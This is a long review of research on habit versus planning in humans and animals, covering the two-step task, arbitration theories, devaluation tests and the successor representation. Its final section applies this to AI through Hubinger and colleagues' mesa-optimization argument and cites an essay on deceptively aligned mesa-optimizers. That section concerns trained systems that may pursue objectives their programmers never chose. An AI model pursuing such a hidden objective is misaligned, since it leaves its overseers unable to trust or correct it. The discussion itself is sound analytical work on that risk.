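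A participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink pair of symbols 70 per cent of the time and to a blue pair 30 per cent of the time. For B, the percentages are reversed. The participant then chooses one symbol from the pair and wins either money or nothing. Each of the four coloured symbols has its own chance of winning, which drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the participant has to keep learning.

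Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. A participant chooses A and gets the blue pair, which is the rare result, then picks one of the blue symbols and wins a reward of 1. Both kinds of learner raise that symbol's value to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The model-free learner also gives A credit for the win and raises its value to 0.6 by the same sum. B is still worth 0.5, so the learner chooses A again. The planner knows that A seldom leads to blue and works out

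value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of B = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

The planner switches to B, because B is more likely to lead back to the blue symbol. If A had led to pink as usual and the participant had won there, the planner would have valued A at 0.57 and B at 0.53. Both learners would then have chosen A again, so only the rare transitions distinguish them.

The model-free figure of 0.6 applies when the final reward counts in full towards the first choice. A further parameter, λ, sets how much the reward counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in full). When λ is 0, the model updates A using only the value the blue symbol had before the win, so A stays at 0.5 on this trial and rises only on later ones.

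Seventeen adults did 201 trials each in a brain scanner. They knew beforehand that each first symbol led mainly to one pair, but not which. As a group they showed both patterns: they tended to repeat a first choice that had ended in a win, and this tendency depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that mixes the two values:

value used = w × planned value + (1 − w) × stored value

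The median weight on planning, w, was 39 per cent, which left 61 per cent for model-free learning, and the median λ was 0.57. At the end of the worked example, someone with both median values would value A at about 0.546 and B at about 0.527, and would lean slightly towards repeating A. A quarter of people put 29 per cent or less of the weight on planning and a quarter put 59 per cent or more, though seventeen people is a small sample for estimating this spread.

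The brain scans did not fit the idea of two separate controllers. The ventral striatum receives dopamine, and researchers had linked it to δ. Daw and colleagues expected its activity to follow the model-free prediction error alone, but it also reflected planned values, more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. They suggested that a planner might help train the stored values, much as the rat learned to avoid the lever by rehearsing overnight in its head. But a scanner measures blood flow, so the two parts of the signal could have come from different cells.

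Researchers have since given the task to children, patients and artificial neural networks, and critics have questioned whether its results distinguish two strategies. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a study of young people that found almost no sign of planning in children and a gradual increase in planning through adolescence.

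### Tracking each controller's recent errors

The 2011 experiment treated w as fixed for each person, so it could not show what makes people shift between planning and habit. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) proposed in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning* that the brain tracks how well each controller has been predicting and gives more weight to the more reliable one.

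The model-free learner makes reward prediction errors, while the planner makes state prediction errors, which measure how unexpected the situation that follows an action was. If the planner had given that situation a probability of 0.7, the error is 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. The theory treats a controller as reliable after a run of small errors. It also includes a standing bias towards model-free learning, to allow for the effort of planning. Unlike Daw and colleagues' theory, it compares the controllers as a whole rather than separately for each action, and it blends their values rather than using only one controller's.

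While people did the experiment in a scanner, activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, rose and fell with the reliability of both controllers. A later experiment by some of the same researchers, *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, replicated this and found that the activity most closely followed the reliability of whichever controller was more reliable at the time. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* reports activity that overlapped with this on the right side of the brain when people weighed advice from others against their own experience, so the region's role may not be specific to habit and planning.

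Lee and colleagues suggested that the region turns down the model-free system when planning should take over. A correlation cannot establish this, because activity that tracks the better controller's reliability might only reflect how confident a person is about the next choice. In a 2019 review of the field, Balleine and Dezfouli considered it still unknown whether an arbitrator regulates the two systems at all.

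*Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) provides causal evidence about a neighbouring region. Disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses made people's choices more model-free. Disrupting the left side reduced planning only in people with poor working memory. These results show that planning depends on the region, but they don't show where the brain decides to plan, or whether it makes such a decision at all.

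### Raising the stakes

In the uncertainty and reliability theories, the amount of money at stake doesn't affect which controller the brain uses, because a bigger prize doesn't make either controller more accurate. But if people plan only when the benefit justifies the effort, they should plan more when the prize is bigger.

The two-step task turned out to be unsuitable for the obvious test of this, which was to raise the prizes. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated players ranging from purely model-free to purely model-based and found that planners won no more than the others. The worked example suggests two reasons. The planner's better choice was worth only 0.04 more than the other, or about four extra wins in a hundred trials, and a single win or loss is weak evidence of a symbol's true chance of paying. Among 197 people, those who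 planned more did not earn reliably more.

Kool and colleagues therefore designed a version in which planning earns more points. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second, and each planet gives a number of points that drifts over time. A model-free learner keeps a separate value for each of the four ships, so a good result with one pair doesn't change its values for the other. A planner takes into account that both pairs lead to the same planets, so it can apply what it learned from one pair to the other. Among 184 people, those who planned more earned more points, with a correlation of 0.55.

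In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool et al. (2017) then told people at the start of each trial whether its points would count once or five times. In the new version of the task, 98 people planned more when the stakes were high. Their median weight on planning rose from 0.65 to 0.87 in an analysis that also allowed every other feature of their choices to change with the stakes. In the original task, 100 people showed no reliable change.

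The second group, whose task gave no extra reward for planning, did not plan more when the prize was large. If people simply thought harder whenever more money was involved, planning would have increased in both tasks. The second group had noticed the stakes, since they chose the option they valued more highly with greater consistency when the prize was large.

Kool and colleagues argued that Keramati and colleagues' theory cannot readily explain the effect either, because in that theory the benefit of planning depends on uncertainty in the stored values. This argument seems a little too strict. If the announcement multiplied all the stored values by five, the value of information would also be five times as high, while the expected loss from spending time on planning, which depends on average earnings, would barely change. But the theory would then wrongly predict more planning in the original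 task too, since it assumes that planning always gives perfect information.

All theories of this kind face the problem that deciding whether thinking is worthwhile also takes thought. If the brain had to plan to make that decision, it would save no effort. Kool and colleagues propose that people learn from experience how much reward each mode tends to bring in a given task, subtract a fixed amount for the effort of planning, and store the result as a value. The decision to plan would then come from model-free learning.

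Later evidence supports this. For *When models matter*, Held et al. (2025) recruited 144 students to do a spaceship task of the same kind. One group first saw frequent switches between the starting pairs, where planning helps most, while the other saw more repetitions. In a later test phase, the group that had seen frequent switches planned more.

### When planning should take over

The four theories disagree about what the brain measures, and only one of them was designed to explain the effect of stakes.

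| Theory | Planning gains control when | Effect of a larger prize on a single choice |
|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues | Its estimate of the action's value is more certain | None |
| Keramati and colleagues | Better information is worth more than the reward lost while thinking | More planning only if stored values rise with the prize |
| Lee and colleagues | Its recent predictions have been more reliable | None |
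| Kool et al. | It earns enough extra in this task to justify the effort | More planning, if planning pays |

They nonetheless lead to similar predictions about when people and animals plan. Planning is worthwhile when its advantage over habit, multiplied by what is at stake, outweighs the time and effort it takes. In a new situation, the stored values behind habits are poor, so the advantage is large. A world model can often help immediately, because a single new fact, such as a blocked road, changes the value of every route that includes that road. As the same situation repeats with the same results, the stored values improve until planning leads to the same choices as habit and only adds time and effort. Writers on AI have since compared these conditions with those under which training might produce a planner.

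Novelty is a reason to plan only when the planner has some idea how the situation works, since otherwise it has nothing to search. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* found that people planned more as a task became more complex, but fell back on model-free learning when it was both complex and highly uncertain.

People and animals should rely more on habit when planning is harder or makes them give up more reward. In an experiment by Otto and colleagues, people did the two-step task while sometimes having to remember two numbers and compare them afterwards. On those trials they showed almost no sign of planning. A plan with many steps takes more thinking than a short one, and in Keramati and colleagues' theory an animal also gives up more by stopping to think when it could be earning a lot in the meantime. A general rise in rewards would therefore not have the same effect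 as a large reward for a single choice. If every reward becomes five times larger, the value of information and the reward lost while thinking both increase fivefold, so the balance between habit and planning stays the same.

The prediction that repetition leads to habit has the most support in rats and the least in human choice tasks. Daw and colleagues found no shift towards habit over the 201 trials of their 2011 experiment, and a later study, *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, reports a similar result after people trained on the task. These results are weaker evidence against the prediction than they seem, because the theories expect habits to form under stable conditions, and the chances of winning in this task keep changing.

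### How far ahead people plan

The planning equation requires searching the whole tree of possible actions. This soon becomes impossible as the tree grows, so a person who plans must leave most of it out. Someone choosing between two actions eight times in a row faces 256 possible sequences, and a chess player has about thirty moves to consider at every turn.

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) investigated what people leave out when they plan. Their 46 participants used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, each key always led to the same next box, and participants won or lost a known amount with every move. On each trial, they started in a random box and had to make two to eight moves, aiming for the highest total.

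A model that searched every sequence to the end correctly predicted 77 per cent of choices. A purely model-free learner fitted the choices far worse, so people were clearly planning, but they found the best sequence less often as the number of moves grew. The first model fitted better when Huys and colleagues added a chance of giving up the search at each step, and better still when they let that chance be higher just after a large loss. They call giving up after a large loss pruning, because it cuts off everything beyond the loss.

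Pruning, or stopping a search at a large loss, can lose people money. For one group, the large loss was 70 and the largest win was 140. A move that lost 70 could lead to a win of 140, for a total of 70, but a person who stopped searching at the loss would see only the −70 and choose another route. For another group, the large loss was 140, and an equally good route always avoided it, so pruning lost them nothing. Huys and colleagues found no evidence that people pruned less in the groups where it lost them money. They compare pruning to a reflex, like that of pigeons that peck even when pecking cancels their food. People weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal wins, but that alone could not explain the pattern.

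People also carried over values from earlier trials. One move lost 20 but usually gave access to the win of 140. On the last move of a trial, they could no longer collect the win and the other key would have gained 20, but they still chose the losing move about 40 per cent of the time. When the model included this attraction to previously rewarding boxes, it predicted 91 per cent of choices.

A planner that stops searching early still needs to estimate the value of the steps it hasn't searched. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) proposes that people search to a limited depth and then use habitual values for the rest, so a single decision can be partly planned and partly habitual. Daw and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2005. Huys and colleagues tried a related idea on their own data,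 using the learned attraction to each box in place of the parts of the tree that people had cut off. This did not improve the model enough to justify the added complexity.

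## Evidence against a clean two-way split, 2012 to 2026

The theories of arbitration predict that practice under stable conditions turns goal-directed actions into habits. Researchers have shown this in rats, though not reliably. By 2018 only one published experiment had shown it in people.

In that experiment, which Tricomi and colleagues published in 2009, people pressed keys to earn M&Ms and corn chips. One group practised for a day and the other for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it and went back to the keys, which no longer delivered any food. After one day of practice, people pressed less for the snack they had just eaten. After three days, they kept pressing for it. The groups had only 16 and 15 members.

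*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits through extra practice, two of them close copies of Tricomi's experiment.

| Task | People | Least practice | Most practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 96 trials per signal |
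| Press a key to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press a key to earn snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
| Press a key to earn snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 session | 6 sessions over 3 days |

In the shock experiment, a white square on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which people could prevent by pressing the left pedal. A square on the right did the same for the right wrist. The experimenters then unplugged the electrodes on one wrist, told people so, and showed the squares again. Responses to the now harmless square fell by 74 per cent on average, and responses to the other square fell by 2 per cent. Extra practice did not reliably change this. In the coin experiment, the experimenters announced a stock market crash that made some coins subtract points, and gave people one second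 to respond. People did about equally well on signals they had seen 32 times and signals they had seen 160 times.

The five results differ in strength. The data favoured "practice makes no difference" by about four to one in both the coin experiment and the New York snack experiment, but by less than two to one in the shock experiment. The noise experiment was inconclusive. Even 8,600 presses is little practice compared with years of locking the same front door.

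People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on devaluation tests, and many researchers had attributed this to overactive habits. But if practice barely changes how healthy people perform on these tests, weak goal-directed control is the more likely explanation for the patients' results.

Later experiments had more success in inducing habits in humans. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), people played a phone game, and those who trained for longer were less sensitive to devaluation. Yet the most engaged players, who practised more and earned more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed, which is hard to explain if habits simply build up with repetition and reward. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. Its developers had to exclude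 about half the participants in one version and 30 per cent in another, and had not yet compared the task with other tests of habit.

Experiments on stress have also had mixed results. An earlier experiment found that stress made people worse at a devaluation task, but *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (2025) reports neither effect under acute stress.

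### Responding before there is time to think

People in these experiments may have formed habits but had time to override them. Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) reports that some people learned the correct responses to four signals in a single session, and others over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct responses to two of the signals. They controlled thinking time by making people respond exactly on the last of a series of tones and varying how long before that tone the signal appeared. When people had little time, those with four days of practice made the old response more often than those with one session, but this difference disappeared when they had longer.

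This is good evidence that, after practice, a signal can trigger a response before a person has worked out what to do. But it is not a devaluation test, because it changed which response was correct rather than the value of an outcome.

*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test directly. Two groups of just under 30 people did the same 1,440 training trials over six days. They played a character who contacted four organisations, each by phone or by bicycle, and got to see either people or nature as a reward. For one group, two organisations then changed how they wanted to be contacted. The other group learned that the character was now bored with either people or nature, and that they should stop responding to the organisations that led to that reward. Everyone had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

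In the first group, old responses were most common when people had less than half a second to respond. They were 19 percentage points less common when people had up to 0.3 seconds longer, and 28 points less common when people had more than 1.1 seconds. In the devaluation group, people correctly held back on about 83 per cent of trials even when they had the least time, and they pressed for the unwanted outcome slightly more often when they had longer. Part of that increase is misleading, since hurried people press less for everything. After Rafei and colleagues corrected for this, their index of habit fell by about 0.06 with more time, compared with 0.41 in the first group.

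Adding time pressure therefore doesn't solve the devaluation test's problems. Rafei and colleagues had no group with less training, so their results don't show how much of either effect came from practice. They did find that forgetting could be mistaken for habit. Over the week, people's knowledge of which organisation led to which reward fell from 93 to 79 per cent, and those who knew less tended to distinguish less between wanted and unwanted outcomes. These people may have been acting on a goal but forgotten how to reach it.

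*The evaluation of devaluation* argues that an incomplete devaluation can cause the same mistake, because someone who has eaten a lot of chocolate may still want a little more. Eder and colleagues avoided this problem by making a currency worthless. They expected people to have to suppress the responses that the currency's cue prompted, and expected more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region linked to effortful control. Activity there fell instead. The cue seems to have lost its influence without extra effort at control, although a brain scan is only indirect evidence of that.

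Goals can influence habitual responses even under severe time pressure. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026), 60 people pressed keys to match targets on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each. In some blocks the targets repeated a sequence of twelve positions, which people came to follow automatically. Occasionally two targets appeared at once, one rewarded 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. People relied on the learned sequence when it led to the better target and suppressed it when it led to the worse one.

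### A habit that looks like planning

The two-step task was meant to avoid the problems of devaluation by measuring planning on every trial. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed that a habit can produce the choices that researchers take as evidence of planning.

They used a simplified version of the task with only one choice, between A and B. Choosing A leads to pink 80 per cent of the time and to blue otherwise, and for B the percentages are reversed. One colour gives a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these reward rates swap from time to time.

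As in the original task, a planner that values both colours equally will switch to B after choosing A, landing on blue and winning. Another player could have no world model and only four fixed rules, each triggered by what happened on the last trial.

| Last trial | Rule-follower's next choice | Planner's next choice, from equal values |
|---|---|---|
| Won at pink | A | A |
| Won at blue | B | B |
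| Won nothing at pink | B | B |
| Won nothing at blue | A | A |

Model-free learning can produce these rules. The player treats the last result as a cue, much as a rat might treat a light, and stores separate values for A and B after each of the four cues. If the player begins by choosing at random, then after a win at pink there is an 80 per cent chance that pink is the better colour. If it is, A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If it isn't, A wins with probability 0.32. On average A is then worth 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 0.61, while B is worth about 0.39. (This ignores the occasional trial on which the colours have just swapped.) Trial and error moves the stored values towards these figures, so the player learns to choose A after a win at pink without ever learning that A leads to pink.

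Experimenters can detect this habit by checking how choices depend on earlier trials. A planner's choice depends on many of them, most strongly on the recent ones, whereas the rule-follower's depends only on the last. But Akam and colleagues also simulated a player that keeps a running estimate of which colour is better and has one fixed response for each colour. Its choices resembled a planner's even over many trials, and it won about as often. The researchers could tell the two apart only by fitting a model of each to the data, which they could do only because they had already thought of both strategies.

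A better solution is to change the routes. Suppose A starts leading mostly to blue. After a win at blue, the rule-follower still chooses B, which now usually leads to pink, while a planner that has noticed the change chooses A. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a version of the task with such reversals. In principle, a player with a longer list of cues could learn to handle reversals if they happened often enough. An experimenter who sees only choices can therefore rule out particular habits, but not every possible set of rules, whether the player is a rat or a computer program. The most informative test is a change the player has never encountered, because the player has had no chance to learn a rule for it.

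Akam and colleagues also found a simpler problem. In their version of the task, even an ordinary model-free learner seemed to take account of rare transitions. When it strongly preferred A, pink had usually been rewarded often, so choosing A tended to bring either a common transition and a win or a rare transition and a loss. The learner then chose A again because it already preferred A. A statistical correction removes this effect.

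These results weaken the original human experiments less than they weaken later versions for animals. In the original task, a win gives little information about the best next choice, so the four rules produce behavior that only faintly resembles planning, and the false effect in the model-free learner is tiny. The participants also knew how the task worked and did only about 200 trials, which left little time to learn such rules.

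### Planning that looks like habit

In studies of people, mistaking model-based choices for model-free ones may be the more common error. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported that people given fuller instructions for the two-step task made mostly model-based choices, with little if any sign of model-free learning. The instructions included a story that explained the rare transitions.

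Feher da Silva and Hare argued that much of the apparent model-free learning in earlier studies came from people planning with a mistaken idea of the task. A player who believes that the first symbol itself affects the chance of winning will choose the same symbol again after any win, whether the transition was common or rare. The standard analysis counts this as model-free, although the player is reasoning from a world model. In their simulations, pure planners with wrong models could appear to mix planning and habit. They also found evidence that many real participants misunderstood the task.

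If they are right, the 61 per cent weight that Daw and colleagues gave to model-free learning does not measure how habitual people are. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) adds that some strategies involve neither model-free nor model-based learning. A person may remember only the last result, repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. An analysis with only two categories will still put this person in one of them. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) points out that small changes to the design can also alter what each strategy predicts.

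The model-free score doesn't seem to correlate with habit in other tests either. Petrie, Parr and colleagues note in *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence* (2025) that most studies found no association between the score and sensitivity to devaluation. In the phone game, an exploratory analysis linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour instead.

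### Habits that store no value

One response is to stop equating habit with model-free learning. Model-free learning depends on past reward, but older theories, such as Watson's, held that repetition alone could build a habit. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that this older view is incompatible with treating habits as a form of reinforcement learning.

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned the older view into a model in *Habits without values*. Each time an agent acts in a situation, the habit of taking that action there grows stronger, and the habits of taking other actions there weaken. With a learning rate of ½, the rule for the action taken is

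new habit strength = old habit strength + ½ × (1 − old habit strength)

For the other actions, the rule uses 0 in place of 1. If a rat presses a lever every time it sees one, its habit strength rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The stored value of pressing rises through the same numbers if every press brings sugar worth 1. When the sugar stops, the stored value falls with each unrewarded press, but the habit keeps growing for as long as the rat presses.

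The rule cannot explain why the rat started pressing, so Miller and colleagues add a goal-directed controller that learns from reward. The habit system copies the actions this controller produces and may later repeat them without its prompting. On this view, model-free and model-based learning are both part of goal-directed control.

Wagner and colleagues used a similar idea to explain their key-pressing data. Their model scores each key by how often a person has pressed it after the same two previous keys. If someone has pressed K on 80 of the 100 occasions after S and X, K scores 0.8. Models in which habit grew with repetition explained people's choices better than models with a constant habit. However, correct presses also earned points, so repetition usually coincided with success.

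Petrie and colleagues measured habit as the tendency to repeat the first choice in the two-step task, regardless of what had happened on the last trial. In 217 people aged 10 to 32, this tendency rose with age. It was also stronger in people with more iron in the putamen, part of which corresponds to the rat's dorsolateral striatum. Iron there is an indirect sign of dopamine activity. But people may also repeat a choice because they are bored, and the measure was closely correlated with both model-free and model-based scores.

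The best biological evidence comes from a 2025 study by Greenstreet and colleagues of mice that had learned to respond to different sounds with different movements. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum followed an action prediction error, the difference between the movement an animal made and how strongly it was already inclined to make it. This corresponds to the term in brackets in the habit rule. By manipulating the signal, the researchers showed that it strengthened the link between sound and movement regardless of reward.

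The mice could not learn the task from action prediction errors alone. In the researchers' account, reward prediction errors first guide an animal to the right movement, and action prediction errors then make that movement stable. Mice, at least, therefore have a mechanism for learning by repetition alongside one for learning from reward, but this does not establish whether the repetition mechanism produces the habits that devaluation tests detect.

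### Chunks inside a plan

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed in 2012 that a habit is a sequence of actions that practice has joined into a single unit, or chunk. A person typing a familiar password decides to log in, but doesn't decide on each letter. The goal-directed system selects the chunk, and its steps then run without further evaluation. This would explain why habits are fast and why people notice a mistake only after they have made it.

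Balleine and Dezfouli support the idea that habitual and goal-directed control cooperate by describing an experiment in which rats learned two actions, each for its own food. The rats always earned the first food with the first action, then the second food with the second. The experimenters withheld both foods until the rats stopped responding, then gave them a free piece of the first food. The rats resumed the second action, which had always come after that food, rather than the first, which had earned it. The food thus acted as a cue for the next action, and it did so even after the experimenters had devalued it. But when they devalued the food that the second action earned, the rats performed that action less vigorously. The rats seemed to select the action by habit, but how vigorously they performed it depended on the value of its outcome.

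Chunks can also explain apparent model-free learning in the two-step task. If someone wins by choosing A and then the left-hand symbol, they may treat the pair as one action and repeat it, whichever colour appears in between. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) reports evidence of both this strategy and ordinary model-free learning from two experiments designed to distinguish them.

Chunking does not easily explain why overtrained rats keep pressing a lever for sugar they no longer want. If the goal-directed system chooses whether to start a sequence, these rats should not begin to press. The theory needs a further assumption, for example that the rat evaluates the whole sequence using an old value.

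### A continuum within one circuit

O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum*, argue that one brain circuit produces everything from habit to deliberation. In their neural network model, one part of the cortex generates a single plan that suits the situation and the current goal. Another part can predict the plan's outcome. The basal ganglia, which include the striatum, then accept or reject the plan based on what they have learned from dopamine signals. If they reject it, the cortex generates another.

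Quickly accepting the first suggestion without any prediction looks like a habit, while several rounds of suggestion and prediction look like planning. The circuit also learns when another round is worthwhile, so it doesn't need a separate arbitrator between two systems.

The model's basal ganglia learn in a model-free way but still help to pursue goals, because they receive the current goal as an input. However, a working simulation shows only that a brain could be organised this way. The lesion studies also fit the proposal poorly, since damage to the dorsolateral striatum removed habits and left goal-directed control intact. O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that this region may be an exception to the basal ganglia's wider role in deliberate behaviour.

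### Storing predictions instead of values

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a compromise between storing values and searching a world model. For each action, the agent stores how often it expects to reach each later situation. It keeps the rewards in a separate list and combines the two when it chooses:

value of an action = Σ (expected visits to a situation × reward there)

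Suppose a rat can press a left lever, which opens a red corridor to sugar, worth 1, or a right lever, which opens a green corridor to grain, worth 0.5. The rat has stored one expected visit to sugar for the left lever and one to grain for the right. It therefore values the levers at 1 and 0.5, and presses the left one.

If the experimenters make sugar repellent, its reward drops to −1. The left lever is immediately worth −1, so the rat presses the right one. The rat passes the devaluation test without searching through any sequence of events.

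Suppose instead that the sugar stays good, but the experimenters swap the two foods. They place the rat directly in each corridor, and it finds grain at the end of the red one and sugar at the end of the green one. The rat corrects its predictions for the corridors, but it hasn't pressed a lever since the swap, so it still predicts sugar from the left lever. It presses the left lever and gets grain. A planner would press the right lever, because it knows that the right lever opens the green corridor and that the green corridor now leads to sugar.

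In 2017 Momennejad and colleagues reported that people adapt better to changed rewards than to changed routes, as the successor representation theory predicts. The devaluation test changes only the reward, so it cannot distinguish a successor representation from a model-based search. Collins and Cockburn describe the successor representation as model-free learning applied to a richer description of the situation. O'Reilly and colleagues think such cases make it harder to separate model-free from model-based control, because the method closely resembles a standard model-free system yet uses information about outcomes.

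### Planning for a goal that habit chose

Habit and planning can also control different parts of the same action. Someone who always goes to the same restaurant may find the street closed and plan a detour without considering whether they still like the food. Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris proposed in 2015 that people store values for goals, select a goal by habit, and then plan how to reach it.

In one experiment, several actions usually led to the same coloured screen. Occasionally an action led to an unexpected screen instead, and the person won something there. On the next trial, the experimenters offered a different action that usually led to the screen the person had been aiming for. People were more likely to choose it after a win, so the win seems to have strengthened the goal itself. A simple model-free learner would not show this effect, because it would credit only the action it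 had taken, and neither would a full planner, because the win had happened on another screen.

A person who acts this way keeps pursuing the same ends but can change the means. They might fail a devaluation test, yet still find a new way to an outcome when the old one is blocked, which a heuristic policy is supposed to be unable to do.

### The case for keeping the distinction

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) defend the distinction between habitual and goal-directed control in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*. Some psychologists argue that habits are goal-directed actions serving goals people don't notice. Wood and colleagues reply that direct tests found no such dependence on hidden goals, and that studies of animals, health behaviour and the brain suggest that familiar settings trigger some responses by themselves. But they reject the idea that any behaviour must be either completely goal-directed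 or completely independent of goals, and want experiments on how habits and goals interact.

This is compatible with much of Collins and Cockburn's criticism. They accept that the two-way scheme has been productive, particularly in explaining dopamine. They object to treating two algorithms as if they were two parts of the mind, when learning also involves attention, working memory and different ways of dividing the world into situations. The double dissociations in rats are still the best reason to think habit and goal-directed control are separable, though they don't show which algorithm either one uses.

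None of this evidence refutes the claim that people act on the current value of outcomes. In all of de Wit and colleagues' experiments, people changed their behaviour after devaluation without having to relearn by trial and error. Showing that people search over plans requires other evidence, such as their choices in the task with six boxes.

There is also good evidence that practised responses can intrude on what a person is trying to do, especially in the first half-second. The evidence is much weaker that practice shifts control of a person's behaviour to a separate system that does not take outcomes into account. The presence of habits also doesn't mean that planning is absent, since the same person can plan a route to a goal they chose by habit, or start a habitual sequence as one step of a plan.

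## Humans as evidence that training can produce planners, 2019 to 2023

The best-known argument from humans to AI depends only on people being able to plan, however much of their behaviour is habitual. Hubinger and colleagues used it in 2019 to show that a process that selects only for performance can produce a planner that nobody designed.

Hubinger and colleagues call the process that trains a system the base optimizer. In deep learning this is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) to improve a score, called the base objective. Most trained networks simply respond well to their inputs. If a trained network is itself an optimizer, with its own internal search and objective, they call it a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is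 a product of training.

The argument from humans has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution is an optimizing process, which roughly speaking selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes.
2. Most of the organisms it produced, such as plants, only carry out fixed heuristics.
3. It also produced humans, whose behaviour comes partly from goal-directed search in their brains.
4. Therefore an optimizing process can produce an optimizer.

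Applying this to AI also requires assuming that gradient descent resembles evolution in the respects that let evolution produce planners. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) gives a popular version of the argument. It compares an insect that mates with anything with the right red dot to a program that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, since both carry out inherited or learned responses. Evolution eventually got from insects to humans, so the essay argues that gradient descent could "in theory" get from the picture sorter to a planner.

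An existence proof like this shows that something is possible, but not how likely it is. Counting species would not help much, because only a species that can plan can ask the question, however rarely evolution produces one. Hubinger and colleagues called the comparison an evocative analogy and to some extent an existence proof, but wrote that they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They based their case on a separate list of conditions under which training should favour a mesa-optimizer.

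### When training should favour a planner

Several of these conditions resemble those under which brains plan. But theories of arbitration describe how an animal that already has both habitual and goal-directed control chooses between them at a given moment, while Hubinger and colleagues ask whether training would produce a planner in the first place.

Variety in the task gives the closest match. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training has no need to build a search. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the best chess and Go programs of 2019 relied on a tree search that programmers had written into them. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy formula for the effect of variety. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still in play. If a system faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy,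 then

bits applied to each situation = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Here P is the total optimization that training supplies, x is the amount of search the trained system does in each situation, and f(x) is how much of P it takes to build a system that can search that much. Training has to spread the rest of P over all N situations, while the trained system can use all its search on the situation it is in.

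Suppose training supplies 1,000 bits, divided equally among the kinds of situation a system faces. Building a system that can search uses 500 of those bits, but search then adds 50 bits in each situation. With 5 kinds of situation, the system without search gets 1,000 ÷ 5, or 200 bits for each, while the system with search gets 500 ÷ 5 + 50, or 150. With 100 kinds, the system without search gets 10 bits for each and the system with search gets 55. The system with search gets more bits for each kind of situation when there are more than 10 kinds.

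This agrees with the arbitration theories, in which planning has its biggest advantage in new situations. But the formula assumes that a good searcher is as easy to build for a varied world as for a uniform one, which Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote cannot be completely true. Search only helps a system that can predict what its options lead to, and a more varied world is usually harder to predict. Complexity also favours planning only up to a point in people, who fell back on model-free learning when a task was both complex and highly uncertain.

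The formula does not match the animal findings on practice, which often turns rats' goal-directed actions into habits. In the formula, more training increases P, which adds the same number of bits whether or not the system searches, so extra training never shifts the system towards heuristics. It can only make a demanding search feasible. According to theories of arbitration, habits take over mainly because they become good enough that further search wastes time, and the formula does not include this effect.

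Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and a search routine can be much shorter than a list of responses. A list of the correct turns in a maze with 10,000 forks needs 10,000 entries, but a routine for finding a path through any maze stays the same length however big the maze is. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that, with enough pressure towards short programs, training on a single maze might produce a system that can solve any maze. Rats in a T-shaped maze change in the opposite direction, at first pausing at the junction and later turning without a pause. But a rat already has whatever it deliberates with and gains nothing by keeping its behaviour simple to describe, so the animal experiments provide no evidence for or against this condition.

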